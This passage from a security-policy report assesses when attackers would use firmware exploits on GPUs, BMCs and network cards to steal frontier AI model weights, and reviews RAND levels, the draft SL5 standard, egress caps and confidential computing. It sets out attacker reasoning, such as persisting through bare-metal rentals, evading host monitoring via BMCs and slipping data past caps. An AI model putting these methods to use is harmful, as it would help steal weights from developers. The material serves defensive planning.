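These cases show that several groups can write implants for closed firmware and are willing to use them. The Equation Group did so for hard drives from many manufacturers, probably with a budget and skills at the OC5 level. Accelerators would be a better target in one respect. Hard drives come in many models, and each needed separate work, but a few NVIDIA designs run a large share of the world's AI, so one exploit might work against many developers.

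Compromising a current GPU's firmware would be much harder than these cases alone suggest. LoJax depended on poor protection of the firmware chip, the HP servers lacked a hardware root of trust, and the Cisco firewalls had no Secure Boot. The attackers are not known to have defeated a working signature check in any of these operations. NVIDIA's current GPUs check firmware signatures, so an attacker could not simply overwrite the firmware.

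The cases may also give a misleading picture of how states use firmware, because they include only attacks that were discovered. The Equation Group shared a computer with other hackers, and the iLOBleed attackers destroyed data and copied an outdated web page. A more careful group that used an implant once, on one server, might never be discovered. The few victims Kaspersky found therefore don't show that firmware attacks are equally rare against the most valuable targets. Kaspersky suspected that the Equation Group reserved the module for its most valuable victims or for unusual circumstances.

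Most of the known victims could also have been reached by easier means, because their PCs ran vulnerable browsers and their firewalls faced the internet. The NSA newsletter, by contrast, describes how the agency used interception to get into networks that were otherwise hard to enter. A frontier developer with well-guarded servers would be more like those targets, and almost everything the public knows about operations against them comes from leaked documents more than a decade old.

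## When a thief would choose firmware over an easier route

In most of the known state operations, intruders used firmware to keep access they had already gained another way. On an ordinary AI server, compromising firmware usually offers someone trying to steal model weights very little that an easier method doesn't.

### The host-control argument

Suppose a server is running a frontier model with confidential mode off. An intruder with host control can copy the unencrypted weights from host or GPU memory. The published attacks on GPU firmware also start from host control or something equivalent, so an intruder in a position to attack the firmware can already read the weights.

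A thief who controls the GPU still has to get the weights out through the network, so the rest of the theft is no easier. The attack might also make the GPU crash repeatedly, which would attract engineers' attention in a production cluster. For a single theft, attacking the firmware adds work and risk but barely improves the chance of success.

The hard part is getting control of the host, and attackers can do that through flaws in ordinary software. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers (packaged programs that share a server's operating system) use GPUs. An attacker could exploit it just by supplying a container for the cloud service to run. The flaw gave the researchers a way into more than ten cloud providers. Microsoft's Azure blocked them from other customers' data, but on DigitalOcean's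 Paperspace they could reach every customer's models, secrets and source code.

The argument for giving firmware low priority assumes that the thief wants to steal the weights only once, controls the host while the weights are on it, can read them from there, and gains control of the host before touching any firmware. Firmware can be worth attacking when one of these assumptions is false.

### Persistence after a clean-up

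An attacker needs lasting access if they want every new model a developer trains or have to send the weights out slowly. Sending one terabyte at 100 kilobytes per second takes about 116 days, and espionage intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. If the developer found the intruder halfway through and reinstalled the software on its servers, malicious firmware could let the intruder continue.

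The GPU's main control processor is a poor place to hide, because the driver supplies fresh firmware each time the GPU starts. BMCs and DPUs are better hiding places because they store their own software. NVIDIA warns that attackers can use a compromised BMC to persist on the systems it controls, often in ways that are difficult or impossible to detect.

Easier methods than firmware compromise also give lasting access. An intruder can keep a second stolen account, hide malware on a machine that the clean-up misses, or recruit an employee. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, which is ordinary malware, lasted more than a year on average. Firmware becomes the better choice only when a developer's clean-up is thorough enough to remove these alternatives, for example by rebuilding every server and replacing every credential.

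### Rented servers that change hands

Some cloud companies rent out "bare-metal" servers, which give one customer control of a whole machine. An attacker can rent such a server, alter its firmware, return it and wait for the next customer. The attacker has legitimate control of the machine but loses it before the victim's weights arrive, and altered firmware is one of the few changes that can remain when the next customer takes over.

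Eclypsium demonstrated this risk in 2019 with an attack it called Cloudborne. Its *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* explains that a provider may not rewrite the BMC's firmware between customers, which leaves any malicious code in place. ITPro's *Bare metal flaw allows hackers to put backdoors into cloud servers* reports that a backdoor could stay active after the provider reassigned the server.

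The problem remained in 2025, when the security researcher Bill Demirkapi examined bare-metal providers that specialise in machine learning. *Metal-as-a-Disservice* (2025), the abstract of Demirkapi's DEF CON talk, describes how weaknesses in firmware, hardware and networks could expose many customers at once. According to a summary of the talk, Demirkapi rented GPU servers and showed ways to take over their BMCs. Demirkapi also put a backdoor in an option ROM, which is code stored on a plug-in card that the server runs as it starts. The backdoor survived when the operating system was reinstalled.

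An OC3 attacker could carry out this attack, since it needs little more than a rental fee and a suitable flaw. But the attacker can't choose who gets the server next. A developer that leases new clusters for years at a time is unlikely to receive a machine that a stranger has used. The risk is greater for a developer that rents extra capacity for short periods from a provider that doesn't check its firmware.

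### Confidential computing and monitoring on the host

Confidential mode removes the main reason for ignoring GPU firmware, because an attacker who controls the host must then get past the CPU's protection, break into the protected virtual machine, or exploit the GPU's firmware.

Breaking into the protected virtual machine will often still be easier than compromising firmware, because the software that serves the model runs there and processes requests from outside, and much of it is ordinary code. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, even on a compromised host. This would close that route too, leaving the accelerator's firmware as one of the few remaining targets. In general, firmware matters more as a developer closes the easier routes.

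An attacker may also use firmware to avoid monitoring. Security software in the host's operating system can detect a program that copies the weights, but not what a BMC or DPU does. An intruder with host control could switch the software off, but a well-run security team would notice that its reports had stopped. A compromised BMC might avoid both problems. A list of BMC research from Black Hat (2026), a security conference, includes iDRACKAR, a 2019 attack that read the host's memory from the BMC. The stolen data would still have to cross a network, where separate monitoring could detect it.

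### Firmware as the way in

The host-control argument does not apply when an attacker reaches firmware before the host. This is most likely to happen with BMCs. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The company's scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet. The following month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source system for BMCs, including one that lets an attacker bypass the login.

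A frontier developer is unlikely to leave its BMCs open to the internet. But an intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop might be able to reach them if the management network is poorly separated from the office network. The intruder could then use BMC flaws to gain control of the host instead of phishing or ordinary software flaws, and BMC flaws can be the easiest of the three to use. An intruder whose packets can reach a network card can use flaws in the card in a similar way.

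Tampering before delivery also avoids needing control of the host, but it requires access to a shipment or a factory. An attacker would have to tamper with a server before knowing which model it will run, then wait for it to go into use. Few groups other than states are likely to have both the access and the patience.

### An illustration with four routes

A simple calculation shows how the value of firmware security depends on a developer's other defences. The probabilities below are invented for the illustration. Each is the chance that a thief succeeds by one route over some fixed period. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

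total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

| Developer | Credentials | Insiders | Software | Firmware | Total risk | Total risk without firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ordinary defences | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| Strong ordinary defences | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.9% | 3.0% |

Blocking the firmware route helps only when firmware would have succeeded and every other route would have failed. For the first developer, the chance of this is 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.9%. For the second, it is 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 1.9%. The absolute benefit of blocking firmware is therefore roughly twice as large for the second developer, but it removes about 40% of that developer's total risk, compared with under 2% of the first developer's.

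The best use of the next dollar also differs between the two developers. Blocking stolen credentials would cut the first developer's risk from 56.1% to 37.3%, about twenty times the benefit of blocking firmware attacks. For the second developer, it would cut risk only from 4.9% to 4.0%, about half the benefit of blocking firmware attacks.

RAND notes that different kinds of attack "can often act as independent paths" to the weights. It means that each can succeed without the others, which is weaker than the statistical independence the formula requires. Real routes to the weights are related in at least four ways:

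- **Shared steps.** If a firmware attack needs host control and host control already gives the thief the weights, firmware never succeeds when the other routes have failed. Blocking it has no effect on the risk of a single theft.
- **Shared attackers.** A group that can exploit firmware is probably also good at everything else. Suppose only one potential thief in ten is competent, and that thief has a 10% chance by each ordinary route and a 20% chance by firmware. The average probabilities match the second row of the table, but the total risk is 4.2%, and blocking firmware cuts it to 2.7%.
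- **Substitution.** A thief who can't use the ordinary routes will put more effort into firmware. If this raises the firmware probability from 0.02 to 0.05, the second developer's total risk is 7.8%, and blocking firmware would cut it to 3.0%.
- **Shared defences.** A cap on outgoing data makes every route harder at once, because every thief has to get the weights out.

Shared steps and shared attackers make firmware less important than the formula suggests, but substitution makes it more important. Substitution probably matters most for a well-defended developer facing a state that wants one particular model.

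### Which attackers would use firmware against which targets

The table shows which route is probably easiest for each attacker and target pair, and whether that route includes firmware. The entries are judgements based on RAND's definitions, the experts' feasibility scores and the known cases.

| Target | OC3: criminals and insiders | OC4: standard state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
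|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | An insider or stolen credentials. Firmware: no | Stolen credentials or deception. Firmware: no, unless a BMC is exposed | Stolen credentials or deception. Firmware: no, unless a BMC is exposed |
| SL3 | A recruited employee or a supplier. Firmware: no | Zero-days in ordinary software, or a recruited employee. Firmware: rarely, to stay or hide | A planted employee or several zero-days. Firmware: sometimes, to stay or hide |
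| SL4 or higher | No cheap route; perhaps an employee with unusual access. Firmware: no | An insider combined with zero-days. Firmware: possibly, if the host can't read the weights | Insiders, supply chain access and zero-days together. Firmware: probably, as one step |

At SL2, an attacker has little reason to attack firmware. RAND does not include insiders among the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, and calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A criminal group would do better to bribe an insider than to search for a bug in GPU firmware.

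SL3 is designed to defend against attackers who have inside access or zero-days. It limits who can use the weights and requires two independent layers of security. This makes theft harder for a state, but confidential computing is not required until SL4, so a state that gained control of the host could still read the weights. It might then add a firmware implant to keep its access until the next model.

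The thief's choice changes at SL4. At that level, RAND recommends confidential computing and advises against trusting software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It also raises the number of independent layers of defense to four, and to eight at SL5. A thief has to defeat several of these layers in one operation, and the firmware behind confidential mode may be one of them. If it is, the thief would use a firmware exploit alongside an insider or a stolen credential.

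Attacks on GPU, network card and DPU firmware therefore become a serious concern when a developer is aiming for SL4 and expects attackers at OC4 or above. Only OC5 attackers are likely to use them regularly. Below SL4, money spent defending against them would usually do more good elsewhere. BMCs are an exception, because attackers can reach them over a network and have apparently already exploited them. Patching and isolating BMCs is worthwhile from SL2 onwards, and so is checking the firmware of servers that other customers have used.

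This threshold marks when firmware defences become worthwhile, but a developer may have to start work on them earlier. RAND generally advises organisations to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before moving to the next, but adds that one that needs to move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures in parallel. Hardware changes are among the slowest.

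### Whether ready-made tools change the choice

A state that already has a working firmware exploit may be able to reuse it with little extra effort, so firmware attacks could be common even against developers at SL2 or SL3.

The main drawback of reusing a firmware exploit is the risk of exposure. RAND notes that each use of a widely applicable vulnerability risks losing it for future operations. If, for illustration, an exploit would cost $2 million to replace and each use had a 5% chance of exposing it, the expected cost would be $100,000 per use. That is 1% of an OC4 operation's budget, which would not deter a state that badly wanted a model.

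A firmware exploit costs far more than the easier routes. RAND cites a phishing service that can defeat common forms of multifactor authentication and reportedly costs $400 a month. A state could try phishing many times before it needed anything better. But failed phishing attempts can alert a developer, so a state that cares more about secrecy than money might prefer a quiet exploit from the start. Ranking the routes by price alone is therefore doubtful.

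In known cases, attackers have used firmware compromise both sparingly and widely. The Equation Group's hard-drive modules turned up on only a few victims' computers, while the group that attacked Cisco's firewalls altered firmware in a widespread campaign.

A stockpile of exploits also loses value over time, which gives its owner less reason to save them. RAND cites an earlier study in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding it was five years. Exploits for AI hardware may have shorter useful lives, since routine driver updates replace the GSP's firmware. Each new GPU generation can also change the design, so a tool that a state built for an older one may not work on the servers running the newest model.

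Ready-made tools make it more likely that a state would use firmware to stay hidden at SL3. But even a ready-made GPU exploit is of little use for a single theft if the attacker must control the host to run it and can already read the weights from that host.

### What AI can do with closed code

All these judgements depend on how hard firmware flaws are to find, and AI systems have made many kinds of flaw much easier to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published results on closed-source software. The researchers gave the model a compiled program without its source code and had it reconstruct plausible source code, look for vulnerabilities in the reconstruction, and check them against the original program. The model found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including firmware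 vulnerabilities that gave the researchers full control of smartphones.

Carlini and colleagues give costs only for open-source targets. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug. Turning one known Linux flaw into a working exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning. An OC2 attacker has $10,000 and several weeks, so one person can now do some work that once required a professional team.

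Other teams have had similar success with software for embedded devices. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that the security company Forescout used an AI tool to find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, which Forescout estimated would have taken nine months without the tool. The software Forescout examined handles network traffic, which is also a main function of network card firmware.

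AI has also found a serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code that most hardware makers use in their start-up firmware. The flaw had been there for 18 years. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's system found it in May 2026 and that an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. An attacker who can reach a server while it loads its operating system over the network can crash it without a password, and can also run code on it if they know the exact firmware version. Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system while Secure Boot was on.

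This flaw is in the host's firmware, not in a GPU or network card. It still matters for AI clusters because companies often start servers over the network when setting up many at once. Two companies found this old flaw only about four months apart, so an attacker with a comparable model could probably find it too.

AI agents still have more trouble finding vulnerabilities in closed firmware than in open-source code. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes tests of AI agents on real firmware from embedded devices. When the researchers simply asked for vulnerabilities, the agents mostly produced guesses that were hard to confirm and often wrong. The agents did better when they first identified open-source components in the firmware, studied the public source code, and then checked their ideas against the firmware, while people decided what counted as proof.

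Testing is another obstacle. *ReproBench* (2026) measured whether AI agents could reproduce known vulnerabilities in the firmware of internet-connected devices. The agents did well at gathering information and analysing the firmware, but scored only 3.7 out of 20 at rehosting, which means getting the firmware to run outside its original device. An attacker can avoid this problem by buying the device. An OC3 group with $1 million could afford a data-centre GPU to test on, and the GSP's firmware is easy to obtain because NVIDIA ships it with the driver.

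Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that models like Mythos are probably weakest on software unlike their training data, such as medical device firmware and older embedded systems, but that an expert in such a system could still use the model to multiply their abilities. NVIDIA's closed firmware is also unusual code, so the first attackers to benefit from such models are likely to be those who already employ GPU specialists. There appears to be no public report of an AI system finding a flaw in the firmware of a data-centre GPU, network card or DPU.

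### What AI can do for defenders

Manufacturers can run the same models on their firmware before they ship it, and they have the source code. In *MJOLNIR*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open-source root-of-trust projects, including Caliptra, which is built into data-centre chips. Their system uses AI agents to look for bugs, given a description of what each part of the code should trust. Other agents challenge the findings, and the system then tries to reproduce the surviving ones in the project's own tests. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs.

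A run on Caliptra's main firmware cost between $7.62 and $180.03, depending on the model. At these prices, a manufacturer can check every change it makes, which is especially valuable for a root of trust, where some errors are permanent. Three projects have used the system on more than 800 proposed changes in four months.

The system also missed many bugs. When MacDonald and colleagues tested it on 34 known security bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, it found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, the reviewing agents dismissed eight real bugs that other agents had found. A manufacturer that runs such a system once can't assume its firmware is free of security bugs, and an attacker needs only one missed bug.

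Defenders also take longer to fix firmware than to find flaws in it. The affected part of EDK II had not had a designated maintainer since mid-2023. The project's maintainers published their advisory in October 2026, but each hardware maker still has to include the fix in its own firmware. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. During those months, attackers can study the published fix to work out how to exploit servers that don't have it yet.

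Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, possibly after a turbulent period. That period may last longer for firmware than for ordinary software because firmware fixes arrive so slowly. NVIDIA can shorten the delay for GPU firmware that ships with the driver, but developers still have to install the new driver across their clusters.

### Whether AI lowers the threshold

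AI makes firmware exploits easier to develop, but it also makes the other routes easier. Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and these are more useful than a GPU bug for reaching a typical developer's servers. It also found a flaw that lets a hostile virtual machine corrupt memory on its host, although it could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. As long as models are better at attacking ordinary software than closed firmware, AI gives most thieves even less reason to choose firmware.

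Firmware will become relatively more attractive to thieves if developers use AI to patch their ordinary software within days while firmware flaws stay open for months. The first devices affected would probably be BMCs and network cards, because attackers can reach them without first controlling the host and their firmware often includes open-source code that AI systems handle well.

Less capable attackers can probably use firmware exploits now, but the exploits are probably still worthwhile only against the same well-secured targets. Firmware exploits that only OC5 operations could once rely on are becoming realistic for OC4, and a skilled OC3 group may now be able to find its own BMC flaws. However easy the exploits become, compromising GPU firmware still does little to help an attacker steal weights from a developer below SL4, because an attacker who controls the host can read the weights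 anyway.

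## Defences that frontier-lab security proposals call for

Developers aiming for SL4 or above have the most reason to defend their firmware, and two documents describe in detail how to do so. RAND's 2024 report lists measures for each of its security levels. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only SL5, in more technical detail. Both call for firmware that is harder to compromise and for measures that should still protect the weights if an attacker compromises it anyway.

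### Firmware in RAND's security levels

At SL2, RAND expects a developer to install security updates within 21 days on production systems and within seven days on personal devices. At SL3, it expects critical updates within seven days on production systems and within two days on personal devices. RAND applies these rules to firmware and microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor), and a machine that misses its deadline loses access.

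The deadlines protect against old firmware with public flaws, which is the easiest kind to exploit. A developer that followed the SL3 rule would have fixed the July 2026 flaws in NVIDIA's ConnectX cards within a week of getting the update. But the deadlines apply only once an update is available, and suppliers can take months to provide one, so a developer can meet every deadline and still be exposed while it waits.

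The table shows how RAND's demands on hardware and firmware grow. The last column is inferred from what each measure does.

| Level | Measures that bear on firmware | Attacks they make harder |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Modern devices with a root of trust | Simple changes to start-up code |
| SL2 | Updates within 21 days; security review of suppliers | Exploits for known bugs |
| SL3 | Critical updates within seven days; all hardware from reviewed suppliers; no sharing of machines that hold weights | Exploits for known bugs; attacks by other customers of the same cloud |
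| SL4 | Source-code audit of all hardware; automatic checks before a device joins the network; confidential computing | Exploits for unknown bugs; theft by an intruder with host control |
| SL5 | Hardware built in-house or from a short list of highly trusted suppliers; mathematical proof that key components work correctly; frequent physical inspection | Backdoors from the manufacturer; tampering |

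The supplier review at SL3 is mostly about reputation. RAND suggests choosing independent companies and avoiding any that face allegations of espionage. This might keep out a manufacturer that works for a hostile state, but a reputable manufacturer's firmware can still have serious bugs. The ban on sharing machines is more useful against firmware attacks, because it stops another customer on the same server from attacking the network card from a virtual machine. It does not protect against firmware that a previous customer of that server altered.

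At SL4, RAND calls for the source code of all hardware to be audited and validated as secure, and says that network cards and GPUs are "currently a particularly large gap". NVIDIA keeps nearly all its GPU firmware closed, so a developer can't audit it alone. A developer that uses NVIDIA's GPUs therefore does not fully meet SL4 unless NVIDIA has shown its code to someone the developer trusts.

The audit requirement also conflicts with the update deadlines. SL4 includes everything in SL3, so a developer has seven days to install a critical update but should also run only audited code. NVIDIA ships new GPU firmware with its driver updates, so the conflict recurs. One solution would be to audit the full code once and then only the changes. AI review of the kind MacDonald and colleagues tested makes this affordable for anyone with the source code.

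For SL5, RAND proposes supplementing signed code with a new kind of device, modelled on the hardware security modules that guard the internet's most important cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights permanently, run the model and return only its answers. Its output limits would be built into the hardware, so hostile firmware could not remove them. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and left open how these devices would work together during training.

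### What the draft SL5 standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is written as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls.

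The central idea is that an accelerator should protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server around it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator blocks the host from the relevant part of the accelerator's memory before decrypting them with a key the host can't read. After the computation, the accelerator encrypts anything the host will be able to see before restoring the host's access. The host, network card and DPU only ever handle encrypted data.

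This design depends on the accelerator's firmware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify the firmware can turn off the memory isolation, the attestation and the encryption. They therefore combine several requirements:

| Requirement | What it would stop | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified boot and manufacturer-signed firmware | An intruder with host control who tries to replace the firmware | A bug in genuine firmware; a stolen signing key or a coerced manufacturer |
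| Attestation to a remote party | Sending weights to a fake accelerator or one with unapproved firmware | An exploit that runs after start-up |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | An intruder with host control who tries to read the weights | A bug in the firmware or hardware that enforces the isolation |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Someone who taps a cable; a hostile switch | A compromised accelerator at either end |
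| Signed code for every computation | A host that loads a program to copy out the weights | Approved programs run in a harmful order |
| Tamper protection | Someone who opens the device to read its memory | A backdoor built into the chip |
| Testing a sample before acceptance | A delivery whose protections don't work | A few altered devices; hidden flaws |

Attestation is most useful when a developer ties it to the decryption key. A separate system would hold the key and send it only to an accelerator that proves its identity and proves that it is running approved firmware. An accelerator with altered firmware would receive only encrypted files. The draft also calls for repeated attestation, with logs that reveal any later changes. It also calls for accelerators to check one another, without relying on the host, before they exchange data.

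Signing every program is difficult because an AI model's computation consists of many small operations, and the host decides their order. An intruder might combine operations that are harmless on their own, for example by moving weights into an area meant for results and then requesting them. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

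The Task Force considers two solutions promising. One is to have the firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that does not require trusting the CPU. This would make security depend more on the firmware. The other is to merge many operations into a few large programs verified in advance, which leaves the host fewer opportunities to interfere. A developer could do this without the manufacturer's help, but it would make the software more complex. The Task Force lists as an open question whether either approach will work for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals.

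In the acceptance tests, a developer checks a sample of accelerators to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid reports and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would find a faulty design or a feature that someone forgot to switch on, but they are much weaker against targeted tampering. If an attacker has altered one accelerator in a delivery of 10,000 and the developer tests 100, the chance that the sample includes the altered one is 1%. If the attacker has altered 100, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 64%. Even then, the developer would detect the tampering only if it made the device fail the test, and a careful attacker would make sure the device passes. The draft separately asks for physical inspection of critical components, including X-rays and electrical tests, which would be better at finding added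 parts.

A developer can't add most of these features to a chip it has already bought. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to write the requirements into purchase contracts while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. They don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Only the largest customers are likely to have enough buying power to influence a manufacturer's plans.

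The draft sets detailed firmware requirements for accelerators but refers to existing government frameworks for the start-up checks of other components. This makes sense for network cards and DPUs if they handle only encrypted data, which requires accelerators that can decrypt the weights themselves. Until those exist, the weights either pass through host memory unencrypted or depend on the CPU's protection, so the firmware of a network card or BMC matters more than the draft's emphasis suggests.

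### Limiting how much data can leave

The most important defence against hostile firmware may be an egress limit, a physical cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit doesn't involve examining firmware, and it applies equally whether a thief uses a GPU exploit or a stolen password.

Without a cap on outbound data, an attacker who had reached the weights of a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) could send them out in 20 seconds through a 400-gigabit-per-second network card. At SL4, RAND would limit the combined output of all connections to a fixed share of the weights' size per year, and gives 5% as an example. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12.7 kilobits per second, so copying the whole model would take 20 years.

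A thief may not need all of the weight data, because models still perform fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, and in some designs part of the model may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. Stealing a tenth of the model would take two years at the 5% cap.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time for the full 1 TB | Time for a tenth (100 GB) |
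|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s network card, no cap | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s connection, no cap | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 50 GB per month (RAND's SL5 limit for an isolated network) | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the weights' size per year (RAND's SL4 example) | 20 years | 2 years |

The SL5 limit in the table is looser than the SL4 example, allowing 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. However, it also covers transfers by USB stick, hard drive and paper, and several people must approve each transfer. SL5 also includes all the SL4 measures, so the stricter cap would still apply to network connections. Because the monthly limit is a fixed amount, it allows a smaller share of the model to be transferred as models grow.

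Keeping copies of the weights in several places weakens the cap. RAND allows a developer to keep the weights in more than one protected system, and the draft SL5 standard allows more than one weight enclave. If each of ten enclaves may release 5% of the weights a year, a thief who has compromised all ten could take a different part from each and have a tenth of the model in about 73 days. To prevent this, a developer would have to divide one total allowance among all its enclaves.

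The cap also restricts legitimate use. At about four characters per token, 12.7 kilobits per second allows roughly 400 tokens of uncompressed text per second. A research team might manage with that, but a public chatbot with millions of users could not. This is probably part of why RAND's experts disagree over output limits.

Thiergart and colleagues consider a different use. Their main example is a developer whose models do much of its AI research, so most of a model's value comes from internal work. They suggest that the enclave hold the systems that need a lot of data and send out only what people need, such as final answers without the model's intermediate reasoning. They don't propose a specific cap, and they note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary outputs.

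Even with a strict cap, a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup or a storage server outside the enclave needs only the decryption key. Sending out a 256-bit key at the example rate would take about a fiftieth of a second. The cap therefore protects the weights only if the developer also keeps encrypted copies inside the enclave, or keeps the keys where an intruder there can't read them. It does little to protect research ideas, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive.

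### When the boundary device is hostile

The device that enforces the cap may have firmware too. If a developer sets the cap in the software of an ordinary switch or DPU, an attacker who takes over that device can remove the cap. The developer is still better off, because one simple device at the boundary is much easier to inspect and guard than thousands of GPUs.

RAND proposes making the boundary device too simple to subvert. At SL4, all traffic passes through specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary programs and accepts only a few kinds of request, such as a request for the model's answer. RAND suggests using either an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose function is fixed at manufacture, or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits the owner can configure. An FPGA is cheaper in small numbers, but an attacker could change its configuration, so a developer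 that chose one would need to prevent remote reconfiguration.

RAND also suggests enforcing the limit with cables that have a low maximum data rate. A serial connection at 9,600 bits per second, a common speed for old computer terminals, could carry about 38 gigabytes a year, just under the example cap for a one-terabyte model. Hostile firmware can't speed up such a link if the electronics on it can't run faster. Software can change the speed of many modern parts, so the developer would have to select parts that are physically limited to the low speed.

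The cap must cover every way out. If the BMCs' management network bypasses the boundary device, it also bypasses the cap. Hostile firmware might even send data by radio, by varying a chip's activity to change its electromagnetic emissions. This channel would probably be slow, but it could carry a key. The draft SL5 standard requires systems that process protected models to be in racks with shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power.

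RAND recommends testing the boundary continuously, using software inside the protected system that tries to copy itself out and contact the internet, and a team of people who look for less obvious routes. These tests are good at finding a forgotten cable or a wrong setting, but they might miss a hostile device that behaves normally until it receives a secret signal, as the bootkit in Cisco's firewalls did.

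Using two devices from different manufacturers would help with this. The draft already requires it for the encryption devices on links between facilities, following the NSA's "Rule of Two" principle. Data passes through both devices in turn, so a bug in one manufacturer's firmware doesn't expose the data. The draft doesn't require two devices for enforcing the egress limit. It probably should, because two limiters in series would maintain the limit unless an attacker compromised both.

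The same reasoning applies to RAND's independent security layers, each of which is supposed to hold even if all the others fail. A single flaw in a GPU's firmware could defeat its memory isolation, attestation and link encryption, so these three defences should count as one layer. An egress limit enforced by a separate device counts as a second layer.

### What NVIDIA's products provide

NVIDIA's current GPUs meet some of the draft's requirements but not others. The table combines assessments by Thiergart and colleagues, Nertney and Mandakolathur, and Gu and colleagues with the findings on memory and link encryption described earlier.

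| Requirement | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware and a hardware root of trust | Yes |
| Attestation | Yes |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | No; it depends on the CPU's protected environment |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes on Blackwell, no on the H100 |
| Verification of all code, beyond firmware | Depends on the CPU's protected environment |
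| Protection against physical attack | Limited |

The dependence on the CPU is the most serious gap for an SL5 system. Confidential mode works only with a CPU that supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which create protected virtual machines. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU's protection can't be stronger than the CPU's, because the protected virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU. Researchers have found a series of flaws in both TDX and SEV, and fixing them takes firmware and microcode updates. A developer that uses confidential mode must therefore trust firmware from at least two manufacturers and keep it up to date.

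Early versions also had practical limits. In NVIDIA's August 2025 release, confidential mode worked with only a single Hopper or Blackwell GPU, which is too little for a model that needs several (NVIDIA, 2025). For servers with eight Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA offered a variant called Protected PCIe. NVIDIA says that this variant's attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches between them, but that it leaves out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Someone who could tap the links inside such a server might therefore be able to read data passing between GPUs.

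The newest generation is closer to what a frontier developer would need. NVIDIA says confidential computing covers its entire Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the protection extends across the CPUs, the GPUs and NVLink, and that every connection is encrypted. This removes the gaps between GPUs, but encrypting the connections doesn't give the accelerator control over its own isolation. Because NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs, a developer would have fewer companies to trust but would depend more heavily on NVIDIA.

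Lost speed and limited availability are becoming weaker reasons to avoid confidential computing. NVIDIA tested Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell GPUs and reported little loss of speed across a range of workloads, but this is the manufacturer's own test of one model, so developers should test their own. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, IBM Cloud and eight other providers that are adopting the technology. Customers will therefore be able to use it, though the list doesn't show that any developer runs its most valuable models this way.

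Switching on confidential mode is also not enough to meet RAND's SL4. RAND sets three conditions: the protected environment must resist physical attacks, it must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it, and it must run only audited, signed code that can't output the weights. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that customers can protect a model without changing their code, but ordinary software for running models was not written to keep the weights secret from an intruder inside the virtual machine. Developers have to meet the third condition themselves by reducing and auditing that software, and they depend on the manufacturers for resistance to physical attacks.

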